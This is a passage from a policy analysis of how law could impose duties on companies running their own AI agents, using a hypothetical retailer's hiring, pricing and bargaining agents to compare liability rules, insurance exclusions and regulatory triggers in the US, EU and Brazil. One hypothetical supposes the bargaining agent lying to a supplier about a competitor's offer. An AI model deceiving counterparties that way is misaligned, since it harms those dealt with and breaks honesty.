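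Most American class actions for money also include everyone in the class by default. But many companies' terms require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and federal law generally enforces those terms. Halden's app could include such a clause. A pedestrian who never agreed to it could still go to court, so an outsider is sometimes better off without a contract.

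Claimants in federal court must also show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the inaccurate files. If Halden's agent wrongly labelled someone a fraudster but Halden never acted on the label or shared it, that person would probably have no claim for damages in federal court.

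### When the insurer will not pay

Winning a judgment does not help if the company cannot pay. Businesses commonly buy liability insurance that covers injuries and property damage, and a small firm that runs an agent may have little other money to compensate a seriously injured person.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

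Whether an exclusion applies depends on its wording. One limited to generative AI might apply to Halden's bargaining agent, which uses a language model, but not to a pricing agent that only calculates numbers. Claims by rejected job applicants usually fall under a separate policy for employment disputes, which may have its own exclusion. Other insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI failures. They have a reason to ask how a company tests its agents, and this may help outsiders more than a lawsuit years later.

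A large retailer can probably compensate an injured pedestrian even without insurance. But insurance exclusions make an outsider less likely to recover damages from a small company, and they weaken the old argument that whoever runs a risky system can spread the cost through insurance premiums.

### Bills for people who never used the system

Legislators in Rhode Island have tried twice to let injured people sue without having to prove that a company was careless. One attempt, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to a "non-user". The matching Senate bill covered only models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost, and it died in committee in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

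State representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It no longer mentions non-users but would still protect them. A developer would be liable, however careful it was, if its AI system caused an injury by doing something that would be negligent, a deliberate legal wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer would not be liable under this rule if the injury resulted from the intention or negligence of the user, or of a company that modified the system.

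The bill would make it easier to apply legal rules that depend on a person's state of mind to software. The court would presume that the system knew a statement was false if a human who acted the same way would have known. If Halden's bargaining agent lied to the lamp maker about a competitor's offer, she could argue that a human negotiator would have committed fraud, and claim against the developer, even if Halden had taken every reasonable precaution.

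The bill defines a developer as anyone who trains a system or fine-tunes an existing model (adjusts its internal numerical settings with further data), even if they sell nothing. Halden may be the developer of the pricing agent, if its data team trained a model on the company's sales records. Halden did not fine-tune the model behind the bargaining agent, so the lamp maker would have to claim against the model maker.

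Businesses opposed the bill. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that the original developer of a model knows little about how others use it and has little control over that use. Gilrein (2026), for the technology association TechNet, called the definition of a developer too broad, warned of the effect on open-source models and preferred a test of reasonable care. These objections are serious for a model maker whose customers use its model in thousands of ways, but much weaker for a company that trains an agent and runs it itself.

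The 2026 bill could also have taken away some of the rights that outsiders already have. It would have given a developer an "absolute defense" if the developer proved that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. The 2025 version limited this defence to strict liability, but the 2026 version would have covered liability under existing law as well as the new claim. Read literally, it might have let a company that trained its own hiring agent defeat a disparate-impact claim under state law by showing that the agent was as careful as a human recruiter. A state cannot override federal discrimination law, so federal claims would have remained. The bill does not appear to have passed by early December.

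## What could trigger duties instead of a sale?

A company's legal duties can begin when it first uses an AI agent, works in a supervised industry, contacts a person or makes a decision about them. Duties can also begin when the company causes substantial injury, or when its agent affects people more generally. Each of these six triggers already appears in a law, official guidance or a bill. The narrower triggers are easier to apply, but they miss most of what Halden's agents do to shoppers and suppliers. A general impact test could cover all three agents, but it would need thresholds that a company can check in advance.

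### The case against regulating a fixed system

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise laws built around a fixed artifact, meaning a model or system that someone can describe and assess before release. The EU AI Act largely works this way. It classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and identifies the most powerful general-purpose models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. But an agent's risk also depends on where it works, which tools it can use and what its owner allows it to do, all of which a company can change without changing the model or its stated purpose.

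Suppose Halden's bargaining agent can only propose payment terms, and Halden then lets it cancel existing orders too. The model and its purpose of dealing with suppliers haven't changed, but the agent can now leave the lamp maker with 2,000 lamps that nobody has paid for. Halden's duties under the AI Act would probably stay the same.

Under California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, duties depend on who developed a model rather than on a sale, and the main ones fall on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as an improvement, but warn that smaller companies can also build or run highly capable agents. They want regulators to pay more attention to an agent's tools and permissions, and to make more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

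Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism is convincing on permissions, but the AI Act already covers use as well as artifacts. An intended purpose is a kind of use, deployers have duties for as long as they use a high-risk system, and Recital 97 withholds its exemption for internal models when people's rights are affected. A fixed system also has an advantage as a trigger, because a company can test it before anyone gets hurt. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how badly the Act's duties fit agents, not its scope, which covers them in principle. A better trigger would therefore not be enough without suitable duties.

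### First use

The AI Act's duties can begin when a company puts a system into service "for own use". This trigger is convenient because Halden knows the day each agent first dealt with a real outsider, and it covers all three agents. But most of the duties apply only to systems used for purposes on the Act's high-risk list, which doesn't include the pricing agent's purpose and usually doesn't include the bargaining agent's.

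When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could cost a supplier another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight could cost a user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates are old and were made for an earlier version of the Act, but they suggest a large retailer could easily afford to comply.

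Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives people no right to sue, which leaves enforcement almost entirely to the authorities. A law triggered by first use can still include that right. The new product liability directive also covers products from their first use, and it lets an injured person claim compensation in court.

### Use in a supervised industry

In 2011, long before companies had AI agents, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered the models a bank used, whether the bank had built or bought them. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people with some independence from the developers validate them, and review them at least once a year.

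On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced most of SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which faults are sought by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

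This would be useful at Halden, which has no customers to check its agents. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors. Even if a bank can't see the vendor's code, it should still find out how the model works, test it and document any changes the bank makes.

However, SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's statistical credit model but not a language-model agent that reads the same loan applications. The guidance does not define "agentic", so it is unclear how to treat an ordinary statistical model that approves loans without human involvement. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises the guidance for expecting banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, but according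 to CRA, they had not yet done so in July.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law.

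It also protects banks more than borrowers. The Federal Reserve describes model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses or errors in a bank's accounts. A bank might worry little about a model that wrongly turned away 10,000 reliable borrowers if the bank's profits held up. Borrowers would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending.

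A sector rule can be stricter and can protect outsiders directly. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine has banned AI systems from telling patients their diagnosis. The resolution was due to take effect in late August 2026. Medical institutions must also set up internal controls, whether they develop their own systems or get them from someone else. But no sector rule helps Halden's outsiders, because nobody supervises furniture shops this way.

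### Contact with a person, or a decision about one

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits calling a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. It applies to whoever makes the call, regardless of whether they are selling anything or who made the software.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in a primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, declared that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that district courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act, but it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not artificial.

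The person called can sue for $500 per call even if they lost nothing, and a court can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general and the FCC can also act. If Halden gave its bargaining agent a voice and had it call 300 American lamp makers, without their consent, on mobile numbers it found online, Halden could owe $150,000. But American law gives a lamp maker no general claim over a 90-day payment term, even though the term could cost her much more than an unwanted call.

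The Act is easy to comply with, since a company can get consent first or have a human make the call. But it regulates only the call, not what happens afterwards. Someone who gives a company her number generally counts as having agreed to calls about the matter in question, so Halden's existing suppliers and applicants would often have no claim. In any case, all three of Halden's agents communicate in writing, so the Act doesn't cover them.

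Duties triggered by a decision about a person would work better for the applicant. Colorado's law applies to systems that "make, guide, or assist" a decision, so it covers the hiring agent but not the other two. Businesses dispute how much influence on a decision should bring a system under the law.

### Substantial injury and the Rite Aid case

The FTC can act against unfair business practices even if no law specifically covers the technology involved. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers which is not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". The injury must also outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition.

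In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops to look for people whom staff had previously suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It got the technology from two companies and did not sell it. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the person around the shop, tell them to leave or call the police.

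The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and that it produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, the software flagged one person in more than 130 shops, including hundreds of times each in New York and Los Angeles. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC also said that mistakes were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Customers could hardly avoid the system, because Rite Aid did not tell them about it.

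Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. But it accepted an order that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses another automated biometric security system, it has to test the system for accuracy and bias, tell people when it adds them to a database, and investigate complaints. These duties would suit many in-house agents, but the order binds only Rite Aid, came years after the harm, and gave the girl nothing.

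The FTC's test might also cover the pricing agent. Under a 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial. In *Orkin* (1988), a federal appeals court applied that idea to a pest-control company that had broken its contracts by raising the annual fees of about 207,000 customers. Unlike Orkin's customers, though, Halden's shoppers have not been promised a fixed price. Halden could also argue that shoppers can avoid a high price by shopping elsewhere, though that is harder for those who do not know that others pay less.

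The applicant and the lamp maker would have more trouble, because neither is a typical consumer. The FTC has protected job seekers from false job offers and small businesses from dishonest sellers, but a large customer's harsh payment terms are not much like either.

A company's main difficulty is predicting what the FTC will consider unfair. Halden cannot look up whether a 2% error rate in a fraud detector counts as substantial injury. Outsiders cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers.

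### Rights for anyone affected

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers the development and use of AI systems that have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", whether or not they are sold. Governments that join must ensure that people whose rights a system significantly affects can get relevant information and complain. They must also require assessments that consider the severity and likelihood of the effects.

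The convention binds governments rather than companies. Each government can either apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with those risks in some other way. Halden's hiring agent could interfere with the right not to suffer discrimination, but no human right guarantees payment within 30 days or a cheap table. An applicant cannot sue Halden under the convention. In the EU, she may gain little from it, because the Commission intends to implement it through the AI Act.

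Brazil's AI bill goes further. It would create an "applicator" role for anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). The definition mentions configuring a system, so it fits Halden's hiring and bargaining agents unusually well. Zanatta and Rielli support the bill and write for Data Privacy Brasil, which helped draft it.

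Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) sets out the bill's wording, which gives rights to any affected "person or group". By contrast, Korea's law defines affected persons but gives them almost no rights. Under the bill, people affected by a system at any level of risk would have the right to know that they are dealing with AI, as well as rights to privacy and protection from unlawful discrimination. Companies would tell people about the AI partly through standard icons. People could enforce these rights through a public authority or in court, individually or as a group.

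People affected by high-risk systems also have the right to get an explanation, to contest the result and to have a human review it. These rights would help the applicant, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. The shopper would probably see an icon but get no explanation of her price. The lamp maker would be in much the same position, if a business counts as an affected person. Regulators could add other uses to the list based on how likely and how severe their effects are.

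The bill still ties impact assessments to the market. As Zanatta and Rielli summarise it, companies must assess the impact of a high-risk system if they introduce or circulate it "in the market". Halden could argue that an agent that only it uses never reaches the market. In late 2024, after requests from industry, legislators also weakened the bill by removing provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in impact assessments.

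Brazil's Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but it has since been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies. TozziniFreire reports that Chamber leaders had agreed to vote on 27 May 2026, then postponed the vote because of political disagreements and the October elections. By 1 October, deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still stalled in late November, and Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, attributed the delay to a well-organised group of deputies aligned with large technology companies.

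### The six triggers compared

| Trigger and example | Which of Halden's agents it covers | Can a company tell in advance? | Cost of complying | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use (EU AI Act) | All three, but the main duties only for hiring | Mostly | High for listed purposes, low for others | National authorities |
| Supervised industry (SR 26-2) | None | Yes, except that "agentic" is undefined | High for a large bank with many models | Bank supervisors, indirectly |
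| Contact (US telephone law) | None, unless they telephone | Yes | Low | The person called, state attorneys general and the FCC |
| Decision about a person (Colorado) | Hiring | Mostly, apart from disputes about influence | Moderate: notices, explanations and reviews | State attorney general |
| Substantial injury (FTC Act) | Perhaps pricing; the others are doubtful | Often not | Hard to predict | FTC |
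| General impact (Brazil's bill) | All three in principle, but the main rights only for hiring | Yes for listed uses; less clearly for others | Low for basic information, higher for listed uses | Authorities, and affected people in court |

A company's first use of an agent is the only trigger that is both broad and easy to recognise. But it would trigger the same duties for a program that sorts Halden's stockroom as for one that rejects 2,000 applicants, so the EU also needed a list of purposes. Brazil's bill uses a list for the same reason. Neither list covers a furniture shop's prices and payment terms, although these may cost outsiders more in total than some of the listed uses.

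### Does everything affect someone?

One objection to a general impact trigger is that almost everything a business does affects someone. In *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, an amendment to the Brazilian bill, Senator Esperidião Amin complained that the bill's definition of an affected person included people whom a system affected only indirectly, or even helped.

It would be absurd for a law to give everyone affected by an agent's decision a right to an explanation. If Halden's agent ends the lamp maker's contract, for example, her eleven employees may lose their jobs, the café where they eat lunch may lose customers, and a rival lamp maker gains an order. Amin proposed counting only people who suffer serious harm as a direct result of a system.

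That would make the rights hard to use. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the agent had seriously harmed her before she could demand the explanation that might reveal the harm. A better test would be whether the agent is likely to cause serious harm to people in her position. She could then get an explanation without first proving that her rejection was wrong, because Halden's agent rejects job applicants. The café owner would have no such right, because the agent never dealt with her.

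Amin also wanted impact assessments to weigh a system's benefits against its harms. This is reasonable, and the FTC's test already does something similar. But an assessment should still show a loss to one group when another group benefits. Halden's bargaining agent may let it sell cheaper lamps, which helps shoppers but not a supplier who goes bankrupt waiting for payment.

Courts have long used a test based on effects. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said that she had fallen ill after finding a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. Lord Atkin wrote that people owe this duty to "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that they ought to have them in mind. The idea has lasted more than ninety years, but only because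 judges limited it, especially for purely financial loss. A law on AI agents would also need limits, and legislators could set numerical ones instead of leaving them to judges.

### A worked threshold

EU environmental law already combines fixed thresholds with judgement. Certain large projects, including pig farms with more than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kilograms, always need an assessment of their environmental effects. National authorities decide whether smaller farms need one, based on factors such as the size of the population affected and the probability and reversibility of the effects.

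When the Commission adds uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must consider similar factors, including how severe the harm could be, how many people a system could affect and how easily someone could reverse its results. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight areas already on the list, and none of them covers furniture prices.

A legislature could apply the same factors to each company's agents. Suppose a company had to test an agent before use, keep records and give outsiders a way to challenge its actions if the agent was likely to deal with at least this many outsiders a year:

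| Worst realistic effect on one outsider | If the company can put it right within 30 days | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of a job opportunity, a contract or more than €1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A smaller loss of money | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The threshold is 100, because someone else will probably have the job by the time anyone notices a mistake. Halden's hiring agent deals with 2,000 applicants a year for its American shops alone, so the law covers it.

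The pricing agent raises the price of candles by 40 cents for a million customers. Halden can refund people who bought through its app, so the higher threshold of 500,000 applies, but the agent still exceeds it. No customer has to show that the 40 cents significantly affected her.

The bargaining agent is a closer case. If the lamp maker sells Halden €300,000 worth of lamps a year and borrows at 8%, waiting 90 days for payment instead of 30 costs her about €3,900 a year (€300,000 × 0.08 × 60/365). That puts her in the middle row, and Halden has 900 suppliers. If Halden could make up for the delay by paying interest, the threshold would be 1,000 and the law would not cover the agent. But a supplier that runs out of cash may have to dismiss staff or close, and later interest would not undo that. On that view, the threshold would be 100 and the law would cover the agent. A regulator would have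 to explain in advance which view it took.

The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. It matters more that Halden could use last year's numbers of applications, suppliers and customers to work out before launch whether the duties would apply. The law would need to combine the totals for all of a corporate group's agents that do the same job, because otherwise Halden could divide its shoppers among three identical pricing agents and stay below the threshold.

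Any such threshold will exclude some people who suffer serious harm. A shop with forty applicants a year would be exempt, although being wrongly rejected there is just as bad for the applicant. She would still have her rights under discrimination and data protection law.

### Late effects, small firms and existing law

A company may not know an agent's effects until it has used the agent. Margins at German petrol stations with pricing software took about a year to rise, so a test on the first day would have missed the increase.

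Companies can still estimate many effects in advance. Halden could run its hiring agent on last year's applications and compare the results for men and women. For effects that develop slowly, the law could require a second check after six or twelve months. Heavier duties could begin when the company knew, or should have known, that its agent had passed a threshold. Halden would then not face a penalty for effects it could not have predicted, but it could not ignore its own sales figures.

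Someone would have to check those estimates. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave, because reports written before release soon go out of date. They doubt that the EU has enough staff for this. Its AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025. It paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, offered $200,000 to $340,000. An impact trigger that relied only on regulators would need even more staff, because it would cover many more companies.

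Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. The Commission's cost estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 is about 4% of the price of a €170,000 system, but more than the entire cost of an agent that an eleven-person firm configures for €5,000.

A threshold based on the number of outsiders an agent deals with would exempt most small firms, but still cover a company with five employees whose agent deals with a million people. Exempting all small companies would be simpler, but would leave that company out. Legislators can also lighten the duties. Coalizão Direitos na Rede shows that the Brazilian bill would let the authority create a simplified procedure for explanations, taking into account whether a company is a small business or a start-up. The bill would also waive human supervision of a high-risk system if supervision would take disproportionate effort and the company used effective alternatives.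 The coalition opposes that waiver and thinks companies should not be allowed to market such a system.

Finally, companies can correctly argue that general law already forbids them to discriminate, lie in negotiations or carelessly injure people, with or without AI. This is a good reason not to write separate discrimination rules for software. But general law rarely requires a company like Halden to test an agent before using it or to keep the records that an outsider would need.

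An impact trigger could add those duties, but Halden could meet all of them and still insist on 90-day payment terms wherever the law allows. Only a rule on payment terms would change this, and it would not need to mention AI.
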